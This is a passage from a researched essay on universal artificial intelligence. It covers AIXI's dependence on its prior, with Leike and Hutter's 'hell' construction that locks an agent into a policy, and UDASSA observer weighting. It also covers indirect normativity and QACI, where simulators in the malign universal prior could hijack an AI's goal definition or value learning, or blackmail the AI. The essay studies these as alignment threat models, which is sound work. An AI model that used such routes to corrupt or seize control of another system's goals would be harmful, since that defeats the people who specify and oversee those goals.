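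It isn't obvious that the agent dies when a program stops producing output. The program may have entered an endless calculation that has nothing to do with the agent's survival. No algorithm can remove all such programs from the mixture, so their missing probability may be a defect of the method. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death, and they offer ignorance as an alternative interpretation. Anything might happen after a program's output ends, so the agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations. It then values each policy by its expected utility under the worst of these distributions, using a formula called the Choquet integral.

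If rewards are never negative and can be zero, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, so the two interpretations agree. Otherwise they can disagree. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per cycle, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The discounts for successive cycles are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The table compares always choosing the safe action with always choosing the risky one, before and after subtracting 3 from every reward.

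| Interpretation | Rewards | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Death | −2 and −1 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Ignorance | 1 and 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance | −2 and −1 | −2 | −5/3 |

If silence means death, the shift in rewards reverses the agent's preference. If it means ignorance, the agent prefers the risk with or without the shift, because the worst it can imagine after the silence is the lower of the two rewards. Its preference then no longer depends on where zero lies, but it does depend on which rewards are listed as possible. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and leave open whether there is a better-founded way to rescale the probabilities.

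Their version of AIXI can pursue any continuous utility function, meaning one where events affect utility less and less, approaching zero, the further in the future they are. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if the agent can press a button only once, and pressing it in cycle t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, it always does better to wait one more cycle. When the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, continuity also implies that utility is bounded, so de Blanc's divergence can't occur.

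### A prior that enforces a policy

Changing the reference machine raises the limit on total prediction error by a constant. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) wrote that AIXI, an agent, similarly depends only slightly on the machine, and claimed that it was probably universally optimal. But an example in the same article suggests otherwise. In one environment, a first action of 1 brings a reward of 1 forever and a first action of 0 brings nothing forever. In a second environment, the rewards are reversed. No agent can do well in both, and the agent must act before it receives any data, so the prior determines its choice.

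Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the prior can also control every later choice. Take any computable policy π, such as "always do nothing". Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal mixture ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν gives it zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Then build a new mixture, with ε a small positive number:

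$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This mixture is still universal because it gives every environment in ξ a positive weight. ν and ξ make identical predictions as long as the agent follows π, so no percept can change their relative weights, and the agent keeps assigning probability 1/(1 + ε) to ν and ε/(1 + ε) to ξ.

If the agent continues with π, its expected future reward is V under both components. If it departs from π, its expected future reward is 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected reward under the mixture is at most ε/(1 + ε). The agent therefore follows π whenever V is greater than ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent will stick to any policy that it expects to earn more than a hundredth of the maximum reward.

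The convergence theorem still holds for this agent, so it learns to predict the results of its own actions correctly. It is mistaken only about actions it doesn't take. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for every bit it predicts correctly. If π gets only every third bit right, the agent will do the same forever and score worse than it would by tossing a coin. The threat fails only if the agent cares about nothing beyond the current cycle, or if it expects almost no reward from following π.

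The construction doesn't require an especially complicated machine. For ε = 0.01, Leike and Hutter's bound implies that ordinary programs grow by only 7 bits on the new machine. A program that simulates the new machine on the old one needs little more than descriptions of the old machine, π and ε. If π is simple, both translators are short, so a rule against long translators wouldn't exclude this machine. Another of their constructions scrambles the agent's actions so that all policies look equally good for the first m cycles, but it is easier to dismiss because every program on that machine must be longer than m bits.

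Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), extends the argument to classes of environments that don't include the mixture itself. It adds a version of each environment with a hell, and gives that version much more weight than the original. An ordinary universal machine also gives weight to such environments, but it gives weight to ones that penalize following π and reward departing from it too. The agent's behaviour then depends on how closely the two kinds balance, which the definition of a universal machine doesn't determine.

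These results also undermine the claims that AIXI is the most intelligent agent. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI gets the top score if the agent and the test use the same machine. If AIXI uses a badly chosen machine, its score on the original test can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. Changing the test's machine can also bring the score of an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the maximum. A weaker claim, that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, is true of every policy, because for any two policies that behave differently, some computable environment rewards the first and punishes the second.

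The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would by maximizing expected utility. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. Exploration works well where every mistake is reversible. But the universal mixture includes environments with traps, and an agent can't find out whether the hell in ν exists without risking ending up there. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, an exploring agent, must take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. BayesExp is guaranteed to have an average shortfall from the best achievable value that tends to zero, but an agent can meet that standard by walking into a trap, because no other actions could earn more once it is there.

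## Can it measure how much each observer counts, and can an agent raise its own share?

If a bit string can record everything a person experiences at one moment, the universal distribution gives that moment a weight, which several theorists have proposed as a measure of how much the moment counts. The weight depends on how easily a short program can find the experience in some universe. That depends on physical details an agent may be able to change, such as where a mind is or how thick its circuits are.

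### Moments of experience as strings

The programmer Hal Finney gave the proposal its usual form in *UD + ASSA* (2005) and restated it with definitions in *Summary of UDASSA*. UDASSA stands for the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption. An observer-moment is a piece of one observer's experience so brief that nothing in it perceptibly changes. Under the assumption, each of us should regard our present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, and the universal distribution gives the probability of drawing each one.

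Wei Dai proposed the idea on a mailing list in the late 1990s. In *possibilities for I and Q*, Dai (1998) compared several ways to set the odds. One gives every observer-moment the full universal probability of its world, but then simple worlds that contain enormous numbers of observer-moments dominate. Another divides each world's probability equally among its observer-moments, which fails if a world has infinitely many of them. A third applies the universal distribution directly to the string that records the observer-moment, and this became UDASSA. Paul Christiano proposed the same thing in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011). Issa Rice, in the wiki page *UDASSA*, infers from the comments on that post that Christiano had reinvented it.

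The weight of an observer-moment is the total weight of all the programs that output it. Most of it should come from programs that compute a universe and then read the moment out of it. If the laws take n bits to specify, and locating and outputting the moment takes m, such a program contributes 2^-(n+m), a formula that Finney (2005), in *Observer-Moment Measure from Universe Measure*, credits to Dai. Finney estimated that about 300 bits would locate a brain-sized region in the visible universe, and that locating and outputting the moment might take less than 1,000 in total. Finney (2008), in *Re: MGA 1*, put the complete program at tens of thousands of bits. Nobody has written such a program, but a record of the moment would take billions of bits, so even a program far longer than Finney estimated would outweigh one that contained the record.

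The same comparison resolves the old puzzle that, with a suitable code, we can read the vibrating atoms of a crystal as a record of anyone's thoughts. The code has to contain those thoughts, so the crystal adds almost nothing to their weight.

### Copies and pointers

Suppose a universe has 2^100 places, each with a 100-bit address. A mind at one of them has 2^-100 of that universe's weight. If exactly the same experience occurs at 2^40 places, then 2^40 different programs output the same string, and their total is

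$$2^{40} \times 2^{-100} = 2^{-60}$$

Each copy still needs its own 100-bit pointer, so no program gets shorter. The weight grows because there are more programs to add up. So Christiano holds that running two simulations of a brain doubles the weight of its experiences. In the comments on the post, he adds that a 1/2 chance of two copies is worth the same as one certain copy.

A commenter on *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, where Dai reposted some old messages, doubts that copying a mind increases its total weight. The commenter argues that a program needs an extra log₂(90) bits to pick out one of 90 clones, which cancels the gain from having more copies. This is correct for a program that finds the original mind, follows it through time, and then chooses a copy. With 2^40 copies, the choice takes 40 bits, so each copy has 2^-40 of the original's weight and the total is unchanged.

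The universal distribution includes programs of both kinds, so the effect of copying depends on which kind is shorter. If the only short pointers are 100-bit addresses, making 2^40 copies multiplies the weight by about a trillion. But suppose a 50-bit program can also find the original, by starting from something easy to describe, and then follow it. That program contributes 2^-50 both before and after copying. The addresses' contribution rises from 2^-100 to 2^-60, so copying raises the total by only about 0.1 per cent.

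Rice finds the same ambiguity in the Sleeping Beauty problem. A sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and never remembers an earlier waking. If pointers to the three possible wakings are equally long, the probability of heads is 1/3. If each pointer instead uses one bit for the coin and, after tails, another bit for the day, the probability of heads is 1/2.

In an infinite universe, addresses can't all be equally short. If the address of place n takes about 2 log₂ n bits, its weight is about 1/n². The weights of all the places then have a finite sum, and those beyond place N add up to only about 1/N. Other theories of this kind have trouble handling infinitely many copies of an observer, because no one can pick at random from an infinite set with equal odds. Christiano considers UDASSA's definite answers here an advantage. UDASSA may also explain why we aren't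 Boltzmann brains, which form by chance out of random matter and soon dissolve. A universe that lasts forever might contain infinitely many of them, but they would be so rare that their addresses would be extremely long.

Quantum mechanics makes the length of pointers harder to estimate. On the many-worlds interpretation, the universe keeps splitting into branches, each with its own version of every observer. Finney (2005), in *Re: Many worlds theory of immortality*, holds that copying a mind in a single universe doubles its weight but that a split leaves its weight unchanged. A split replaces one address with two that are each one bit longer, so a 100-bit address with weight 2^-100 becomes two 101-bit addresses with a combined weight of 2 × 2^-101, which is still 2^-100. Finney worried that a given moment might occupy only 1 part in 2^(2^100) of the branching universe, which would make a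 pointer to it longer than the record of the moment itself. This is probably too pessimistic, because splits in distant galaxies usually make no difference to the moment, and every branch that contains it adds to its weight.

Christiano hopes that the number of pointers to a moment will match the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum measurements. If it didn't, he would tentatively reject his version of the theory.

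### Existence or care

Theorists disagree about what the weight measures. Finney takes it as a basic fact about reality, in which only patterns of information exist and some have more weight than others. Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, interprets it as a quantity of consciousness. On this view, if the shortest program for one mind is 20 bits longer than the shortest for another, the first mind is about a million times less conscious, even if the two think and talk exactly alike. Leuenberger prefers this to treating the weight as the probability of being conscious at all, which would allow for a person who believes they are conscious but isn't.

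In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai leans towards a different reading, in which all possible worlds are real and the weights describe how much an agent cares about each. Expected utility multiplies weights by utilities, so an agent that thinks a moment exists half as much will make the same choices as one that cares about it half as much. Dai prefers this reading because any set of weights depends on the reference machine, which makes it partly arbitrary. An arbitrary fact about what exists needs an explanation, but people can have arbitrary values.

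A commenter objected that someone free to choose the weights could put them all on worlds where everything turns out well. One reply was that people don't do this for the same reason they don't rewrite their utility functions to make every outcome infinitely good. They already care about what happens in other worlds, and weights chosen that way would misrepresent that.

Whichever reading is right, no agent can change the universal distribution, because the weight of a string is mathematically fixed. But an agent's decisions help determine what its universe contains, and therefore what the program for that universe outputs. In the comments on his post, Christiano describes this as controlling logical facts insofar as they depend on his thoughts. In that sense, an agent can raise the weight of an experience by making it more frequent or easier to find.

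### Thicker, slower and easier to find

The thickness of a computer is a test case. Finney (1998), in *Re: Is an exact duplicate “me”?*, asked whether a mind running on double-thick wires and double-sized transistors should care if someone shaved away half of the circuitry without changing the logic. Christiano considers running a simulation on a computer two atoms thick, then splitting it into two computers, each one atom thick. If we measure experience by counting computers, splitting doubles it, though the computation is unchanged. It is also hard to say when during the separation the second mind would appear.

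Christiano answers that splitting the computer doubles the number of copies but makes each one harder to specify, and that at least in some circumstances the two effects cancel. Suppose each layer of atoms has a 100-bit address. A program can read the simulation from either layer, so the thick computer has a weight of 2 × 2^-100, or 2^-99. After the split, each thin computer has a weight of 2^-100, and the total is still 2^-99. This answer requires giving up substrate independence, the principle that only the computation matters and not the material it runs on. Christiano is glad to give it up, having found that a naive way of counting simulations led to contradictions.

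Removing a layer instead of splitting the computer loses half of the weight. A simulated person who wanted to maximize the weight of their good experiences would then be indifferent between losing a layer, which they couldn't notice, and tossing a coin to decide whether to shut the computer down. This is hard to accept, and the universal distribution may not imply it. A program that recognizes a computation and follows it through time doesn't get longer when the computer gets thinner. The table shows how some changes would affect the weight of a moment if one kind of program dominated.

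| Change | Programs that number places and times | Programs that find a mind and follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the mind once | Doubles | Stays the same |
| Double the computer's thickness | Doubles | Stays the same |
| Make each moment last twice as long | Doubles | Stays the same |

Finney assumes programs of the kind in the middle column and tentatively accepts the results, including that large, slow minds have more weight than small, fast ones. If a person moved to a computer with a billionth of a brain's volume and a million times its speed, a program could find a given moment at only about 1/2^50 as many places and times. Finney writes that such a move "would be like taking a large chance of dying".

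For the same reason, Finney thinks a stored recording of a brain's activity might have much more weight than the living brain. A recording that survives for 10,000 years gives a program about three trillion times as many moments to target as an experience that lasts a tenth of a second. This assumes that a program can work out the logical relationships between neurons as easily from the recording as from the brain.

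An observer's weight depends on the output rule as well as the pointer. Leuenberger argues that an ordinary digital simulation of a brain would have far less weight than the brain itself, because a program would have to decode layers of software before it reached anything like a neuron. Chips that physically resemble neurons might have more weight than a brain. These comparisons are very uncertain, since no one knows how many bits it takes to recognise the activity of a biological neuron in a description of fundamental physics.

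An agent could also lower a mind's weight by making it harder to find. Rice considers a thought experiment by the computer scientist Andy Drucker, in which someone encrypts a simulated brain, runs it without ever decrypting it, and hides the only key in another galaxy. A program can still output the experience, but it must locate both the computer and the key. If each location takes 100 bits to specify, the weight falls from 2^-100 to 2^-200. Destroying the key later wouldn't reduce the weight to zero, because the program could read the key from an earlier time.

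### Whether the gain is real

A landmark can increase a mind's weight without changing anything the mind feels. Suppose a program usually needs a 100-bit pointer to find a mind, but someone builds a huge beacon next to the mind, out of its sight, and a program can now find the mind through the beacon in 60 bits. The mind's experiences then have about a trillion times as much weight. Rice notes that even a walk in the park might change a person's weight, by taking them nearer to or further from some natural starting point for coordinates.

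If the weight measures how much an experience exists, then the beacon creates more of the experience, as do copies and thick wires, because the theory has no other standard of existence. If the weight measures how much an agent cares about an experience, the agent gains only if it endorses caring about beacons. Any other agent has learned that the universal distribution misrepresents its values, and it can use different weights.

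Manipulation becomes possible when one party relies on the weights and another can change them. If a government divided resources among minds in proportion to their weight, minds would have an incentive to build beacons and slow themselves down, whether or not that did them any good. These efforts would partly cancel out. If 2^40 minds all built identical beacons, a pointer would need 40 more bits to choose among them, as many as a single beacon had saved. Jesse Mazer similarly argued in a reply to Finney that copying the whole planet would not change anyone's weight relative to anyone else's. The same arithmetic would matter to simulators who copy a predictor, because the number of copies may affect where the predictor should expect to be.

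It is also unclear in what sense the agent gains anything for itself. UDASSA assigns weights to separate moments and has no rule for which moments belong to the same person. Suppose a machine copies someone today and copies the copy tomorrow. The three resulting people may have equal weights, but the weights don't determine whether the person should expect beforehand a 1/2 or a 1/3 chance of ending up as the original. The question matters to a selfish agent but not to one that cares about the total amount of good experience.

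### Room numbers and quarks

Nobody knows the shortest program for any real experience, so one can easily imagine a pointer that gives whatever answer one hoped for. A short program also might not divide neatly into laws and a pointer. It could use the same bits both to describe the laws and as an address, and an observer at that address would have a very short pointer.

Simple pointers can also give very unequal weights to people who seem equal in every way that matters. Suppose two people, one in room 1 and one in room 2, have exactly the same experience, and the shortest pointer to each uses the room number. In the prefix-free code from the first section, the number 1 takes four bits and the number 2 takes seven. If the weights are probabilities, each person should think the odds are 8 to 1 that they are in room 1. At those odds, both would accept a bet that pays $1 in room 1 and costs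 $5 in room 2, and together they would lose $4 every time. If the weights measure care instead, someone with one dose of painkiller should give it to the person in room 1 even if the person in room 2 is in several times as much pain.

A defender can say that real pointers won't use room numbers, and that we should treat the two people alike because we don't know what the pointers will use. This is sensible, but it comes from ordinary reasoning about ignorance, not from the universal distribution. A better defence is that some inequality is unavoidable in an infinite universe, because infinitely many equal positive weights can't have a finite sum, though this doesn't justify a factor of eight between neighbouring rooms.

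The weights also depend on the choice of reference machine. King and Ravid (2023), in *UDASSA*, call the distribution universal because it dominates other sampling rules, but it does so only up to a constant factor, which can be enormous. If translating between two machines takes 100 bits in either direction, switching machines can change the ratio of two observers' weights by a factor of up to 2^200. In prediction, more data may make up for a bad machine, but no data can show which of two people with the same experiences has more weight.

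UDASSA also has trouble explaining why anyone is an observer. Finney sums up the theory as "You are more likely to be a high measure information object", and admits that this seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3. Our own universe also contains simpler things than observers, such as quarks. A program that outputs the history of a single quark needs no rule for recognising neurons. If that makes it 5,000 bits shorter than a program that outputs a human experience, the quark's history has 2^5000 times as much weight.

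Finney replies that we should consider only objects whose nature and complexity are similar to our own. But this requires a definition of an observer, and one attraction of Dai's proposal was that it depended less on such definitions. The theory then assumes that we are observers. Its rivals do too, though they don't claim to weigh every pattern of information. Someone committed to UDASSA might instead conclude that rules for finding minds must be shorter than they look. That conclusion protects the theory from what seems to be a failed prediction, but no independent evidence supports it. The problem is easier to handle if the weights are combined with an agent's values. As Rice suggests, a utility function can ignore the number 3, however much weight it has.

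### Why Dai gave it up

Dai abandoned UDASSA several years before Christiano's post. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), Dai imagines that a mad scientist has uploaded you to a computer and will never let you out. The scientist rolls a ten-sided die and, if it lands on 0, makes 90 more copies of you. The scientist then asks you whether the die landed on 0, and if you were copied, all 91 of you must give the same answer. A correct answer wins financial support for your family.

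By the absolute self-selection assumption, the probability that the die landed on 0 is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 91}{0.1 \times 91 + 0.9 \times 1} = 0.91$$

This assumes that every copy adds a full share of weight. Yet you should answer "no", because that supports your family in nine times as many universes as answering "yes". Finney replied that people would still answer "no" if the copies had lived different lives for days, even though it would then seem compelling that they were in the larger group. Finney therefore thought the case might not count against the assumption. Dai answered that if we end up ignoring the probability, we may as well drop it and consider only the outcomes we care about.

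Stathis Papaioannou, another member of the list, pointed out that the case depends on a reward for people whom the scientist doesn't copy. Suppose that each copy instead wins a good meal for a correct answer. Answering "yes" then produces 9.1 meals on average and "no" produces 0.9, so "yes" is better if every meal counts. Dai's method gives the same result, because it applies to meals as easily as to families. Someone using the method still has to decide how much each copy's meal matters, and could use the universal distribution to do so. Dai's argument is therefore a stronger objection to treating the weight as a probability of being someone than to treating it as a measure of care.

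In a second message, Dai questioned the universal distribution itself. There are infinitely many universal machines, and Dai couldn't imagine what would justify choosing one as the measure of reality. Computation is also only a small part of mathematics, and we can't rule out uncomputable structures. Dai tried replacing programs with descriptions in set theory, but that also required an arbitrary choice of formal system and could still leave something out. Dai concluded that without random sampling of observer-moments, there is no need for an objective measure, and each agent can weigh outcomes by how much it cares about them.

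Dai later worked on updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best overall policy without first estimating where it is. The 2007 messages still describe UDASSA as a useful stepping stone, but they warn against programming it into an AI because the AI could never accept that an uncomputable phenomenon exists, whatever it observed.

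## Can it define a goal by picking out a human mind?

An agent that maximizes expected utility needs a utility function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures what people value. A designer could instead record enough data about a person, use the universal distribution to turn the record into a mathematical definition of that person's mind, and make the agent's goal whatever that mind would conclude after unlimited thought. But some of the programs that reproduce the record may compute universes in which somebody else decides what the person concludes.

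### From brain scans to a number

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general strategy indirect normativity. It means specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) turned the strategy into a mathematical definition with four steps.

1. Record a particular person's brain in detail, using scans and similar measurements.
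2. Search all programs for the simplest ones that explain the record. They define a function H, which gives the person's response to any input, including inputs the person never received.
3. Define an ideal computer T with unlimited speed and memory. A Turing machine with an input tape is enough.
4. Connect H to T, so that the imagined person can write programs, read the results and think for as long as they like. In the end the process returns a number between 0 and 1, called U, and the agent's goal is to make U as large as possible.

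U can depend on the agent's actions even though its definition doesn't mention them. The imagined person can use T to compute the universe the agent operates in, see how things turn out there, and return a high number if they go well. An agent that understands this has a reason to make them go well. Christiano hoped that the person could control the agent in detail this way, for instance by rewarding it for replacing itself with a different sort of agent.

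No real computer could run this process, but U is still exactly defined, like the 10^100th digit of pi, which nobody can calculate. The agent only needs good guesses about U. If people can foresee that the imagined person would condemn torture, an agent that reasons as well as people should foresee it too.

One commenter objected with a variant of the definition that replaces the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to compute from the scans but infeasible to reverse. The variant adds a first step that recovers the scans by trying every possibility, so it picks out the same U. People who know where the hash came from can still tell that U gives torture a low value, but an agent that has only the definition can't. So a definition can be exactly right and still useless to the agent that has to follow it. Christiano had suggested that the agent could borrow people's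 models of one another, or just ask them, but the commenter couldn't see what the agent would ask.

The imagined person might also fail at the task. They start alone, and may have to build a pleasant place to live and a community of colleagues before they make any progress on ethics. Commenters worried that the person's values would drift, that they would put off the work forever, or that they would turn out to be selfish and favour the people inside the process over those outside. The forum post *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* also argues that an unconstrained search through all possible futures would find *siren worlds*, which are terrible but look so attractive that they would fool anyone who inspected them. Christiano didn't consider the proposal an adequate solution, but thought it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible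 consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

### Why the scans need a prior

The second step uses the universal distribution to predict how the person would respond to new situations. The record covers only situations the person has been in. Infinitely many functions agree with it but disagree about what the person would do with an unlimited computer, and the scans alone can't show which is right. As in any forecast with the universal distribution, the programs are weighted. Among the programs that fit the record and answer a new input, the probability of a response is the share of the weight that belongs to programs giving that response.

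A program can fit the record by listing it verbatim and answering every later input with a zero, but it has to be about as long as the record. If the record has a trillion bits and a program that models the brain can reproduce it in half a trillion, the model has 2^(500 billion) times the weight of the list. Nobody has to define a neuron or specify which signals carry thoughts. A program that captures these regularities needs fewer bits to reproduce the scans, so the search favours it.

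### After the record ends

The shortest program that fits the record may compute the whole universe rather than model the brain. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) points out that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour consists mostly of that description. Hutter guessed that the laws of physics might fit into 16,000 bits. Even with generous allowances for a pointer, an output rule and the outcomes of a great many chance events, a program that computes our universe and reads the scans out of it could be far shorter than half a trillion bits.

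Such a program simulates the person together with their real surroundings, so it computes what they actually did after the scan, perhaps going home for dinner. The definition instead depends on what they would do with an unlimited computer. To compute that, the program needs extra code that replaces the real surroundings with T, and the record contains no examples of such a replacement.

Christiano also described a worse possibility, that an agent with far greater resources might be simulating the person. The agent could control the result by changing the person's surroundings without the person noticing. A program that computes this agent's universe fits the record as long as the simulation is accurate up to the last scan.

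| What the program computes | Source of the information about the person | What follows the record |
|---|---|---|
| A brain | The program's own code | The person's response to T |
| Our universe | Physics, plus a pointer | What the person really did next, unless extra code connects T |
| A simulator's universe | The simulator's own reconstruction | Whatever the simulator chooses |

The convergence theorem does not protect against this, because it relies on later observations to eliminate wrong programs. Nobody will ever observe the imagined person at the unlimited computer, so no observation can distinguish the simulator's program from one that models the person without manipulation. The goal depends on what the programs predict after the record ends, when their weights are final. A longer record reduces the weight of programs that model the person badly, but it does not reduce the weight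 of a simulator's program that reproduces the person perfectly.

The amount of weight a simulator needs depends on how the definition combines programs. If it uses only the shortest program, a one-bit difference in length can decide the entire goal. If it averages over all of them, a simulator with little weight can still determine a choice by giving extreme ratings. Suppose honest programs have 99 per cent of the weight and rate action A at 0.700 and action B at 0.695, while a simulator with the other 1 per cent rates A at 0 and B at 1. The weighted averages are 0.693 for A and about 0.698 for B, so the agent chooses B.

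A simulator also needs a motive. Christiano considered agents that follow timeless decision theory. These agents choose as if they were setting the result of every computation of their decision, including those that others use to predict them. Such an agent may realize that others are trying to specify behaviour mathematically, and may shape what they find.

### Could a hostile AI win?

In 2012 a critic questioned Christiano about whether these programs would dominate. The critic doubted, among other things, that people have short descriptions. Human evolution involved an enormous number of quantum accidents, and a program that computes our universe has to specify which of them happened, so the critic saw no reason why the total description should be short.

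Christiano answered by considering how much a person's observations surprise them. Suppose someone who knows the laws of physics and expects to be a typical thing embedded in the universe would be surprised by a total of N bits over a lifetime. Then the hypothesis "something embedded in our universe" gives those observations together a probability of at least about 2^-N. Christiano's intuitive estimate of N was low enough that programs based on this hypothesis should contribute a lot of the weight of a detailed brain scan. He suspected that they dominate, but wasn't sure. He limited the argument to records that cover a large part of a person's experience. The argument is much weaker for a small object such as the text of *Finnegans Wake*, which may take fewer bits to describe directly than to locate.

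One of Christiano's posts gives 10,000 bits as an upper bound on the penalty for a program's running time. The critic had also misread this figure as the length of a person's description. Levin complexity adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so a penalty of 10,000 bits corresponds to a computation of 2^10,000 steps. Christiano's point was that even a program that computes a whole universe would incur no larger a penalty than this, which is probably small compared with the number of bits it takes to specify a person in other ways.

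The critic also worried that a prior favouring fast programs might give more weight to a hostile AI than to a real human brain. The brain is unlikely to be the most efficient predictor of its own decisions, so a clever AI that tolerated small errors could probably predict them with less computation.

Christiano replied that, in general, an AI can't win this way because somebody has to tell it whom to imitate. Suppose it takes half a trillion bits to specify the person, and an AI takes another million. The program with both is a million bits longer than the one with only the specification, so it has 2^-1,000,000 of the weight. Being good at prediction doesn't give the AI an advantage either, unless it predicts better than every other algorithm of similar complexity. If some simple predictor of people exists, it can predict the person without having goals of its own.

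Christiano acknowledged an exception to this reply. An AI that simulates our universe can find the person there, so its program doesn't need to contain the half-trillion bits. The comparison is then between that program and the one that computes our universe directly. The million bits saved by leaving out the AI may no longer be decisive, because the two programs can have different laws, pointers and output rules. Christiano thought that a penalty on running time would hurt such an AI significantly but wouldn't help much overall, and that a limit on memory would exclude programs that simulate universes.

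*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses an analogy from programming to show why the shortest program might take such a detour. If a wordier version of Python had a command, exec, that ran ordinary Python code, the shortest way to do anything complicated would be to call exec. Any security features of the wordier language would then be lost. Even without exec, the shortest way to write a long enough program would be to build an interpreter for a better language first. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what someone types may take a detour through a universe with intelligent inhabitants. Christiano later extended the argument from goal definitions to prediction in general, and *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* expresses many reservations about whether it works there.

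### Pointing to a file instead of a brain

A later proposal, question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), tries to pick out a person by starting from a computer file instead of a description of a brain. Leake explains it in *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*. Leake had been thinking about an earlier scheme, PreDCA, which searches the universe for the agent that launched the AI, and wanted more assurance that the search wouldn't select a nearby fly or the process of evolution.

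In QACI, a computer generates several gigabytes of random data, and a user looks at the resulting file. If the file contains a question, the user spends about a week on it and saves an answer. The real file is random, so this never happens. The goal depends on what the user would have answered if the file had contained a certain question, such as a request for a good way to score an AI's possible actions. The user can also ask for another week and leave notes for the next version of themselves. Many such weeks can run in parallel, in case an accident prevents the user from answering in one of them. The final answer is a formula that scores each action.

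Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal* makes this precise by using pairs of programs to search through all computable universes. One program splits the state of a universe into the file and everything else. The other puts the state back together with a different file. A pair gets more weight if it is simple and fast, and if the altered universe shares most of its past with the original. The definition then runs the altered universe forward until the answer appears. The second program solves a problem with the brain scans by specifying how to insert a new input.

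The approach still relies on simplicity to find the right place, so a simulator can try to make the search find the simulator's copy of the file. Leake distinguishes naive errors, where the search finds the same data somewhere else by accident, from adversarial ones. Naive errors should mostly be noise, since a score read from a random place is as likely to favour one action as another, but simulators who share a goal all push the average in the same direction. One improvement Leake suggests is to give extreme ratings less weight, which would reduce the influence of a simulator that rates one action at 0 and another at 1.

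Leake and Persson add several defences. To help identify our world, the user produces two large files, one before the question file and one after it, which might include a copy of Wikipedia. Each answer carries a signature that takes a lot of computation to produce. For each pair of programs, the search also keeps only the matching states that are closest in time, which stops an AI from taking over the search by later filling space with copies of the file. This last rule compares only copies that the same pair of programs can read, so if a simulator's copy requires a different pair, the search still weighs that pair against the others by simplicity and speed.

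Leake leaves open whether quantum mechanics defeats the scheme. On the many-worlds interpretation, an alien AI that generates n random bits produces every possible n-bit file, including the user's, each in a fraction 2^-n of the branches. A longer file gives the user no advantage over the alien if the user's bits also came from a quantum source, because the user then has that particular file in only 2^-n of the branches too. Wikipedia is better in this respect, because human history is far more likely to produce its text than a random number generator is. An alien that simulates human history, including its chance events, could remove that advantage as well.

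An attacker could also threaten such an agent, without impersonating the user. One participant in the forum discussion *an argument against indirect normativity* grants that a remote attacker could take over an AI by blackmail if its designers hadn't planned for this, but denies that the problem is specific to indirect normativity. In the participant's view, it would affect any AI whose decision theory takes account of logical connections between agents, and even a conventional AI that meets agents able to make credible commitments. The participant adds that nobody yet knows how to describe an equilibrium without blackmail. Leake and Persson consider combining the users' scores with a bargaining rule called Rose, which might make threats less effective.

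### Learning values from a teacher

An AI could also learn its values gradually, without a complete definition of a mind. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) compares this to how children learn values, and notes that people proposed it because mistakes in hand-coded values could do great harm. Armstrong is concerned with an agent that has a motive to influence which values it learns, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that has none. Simulators pose a different problem, because they can corrupt what an agent learns even if the agent never tries to influence it.

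Suppose an agent rates plans by predicting whether its teacher would approve of them after studying them for a year. It has observed the teacher for ten years. One program models the teacher faithfully. A second program computes a universe whose inhabitants reproduce those ten years of observations exactly, then output a teacher who approves of any plan that serves the inhabitants' goals. If the second program has twice the weight of the first and all other programs have negligible weight, the agent assigns a probability of at least 2/3 to the teacher approving such a plan. The agent has no other source of information about value, so if its predictions about the teacher are wrong, its utility function is wrong too.

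The agent can test some of these predictions by waiting a year and asking. This eliminates any simulator that lies about ordinary plans, but not one that lies only about an irreversible plan.

Agents that infer values from past behaviour are vulnerable too. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent looks for the utility function that best explains what its teacher has done. One forum commenter imagined a simulator that convinces such an agent that its teacher is a non-human lookalike, which shares the simulator's goals and acts human to take over the learning process. A human and a lookalike would explain the observed behaviour equally well, so the agent's conclusion depends on its prior. The commenter thought the problem would affect most realistic AI designs, because any AI that reasons well about its situation would consider whether someone has an incentive to simulate it.

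An agent that already knows its utility function has a good answer to this. If its choices matter far more outside the simulation than inside, it can act as if it were outside, even if it thinks this unlikely. With a 1 per cent chance of being outside and 1,000 times as much at stake there, the outside case counts for about ten times as much. But a value learner can't do this calculation, because it doesn't have its utility function yet and the simulators might be what it ought to care about.

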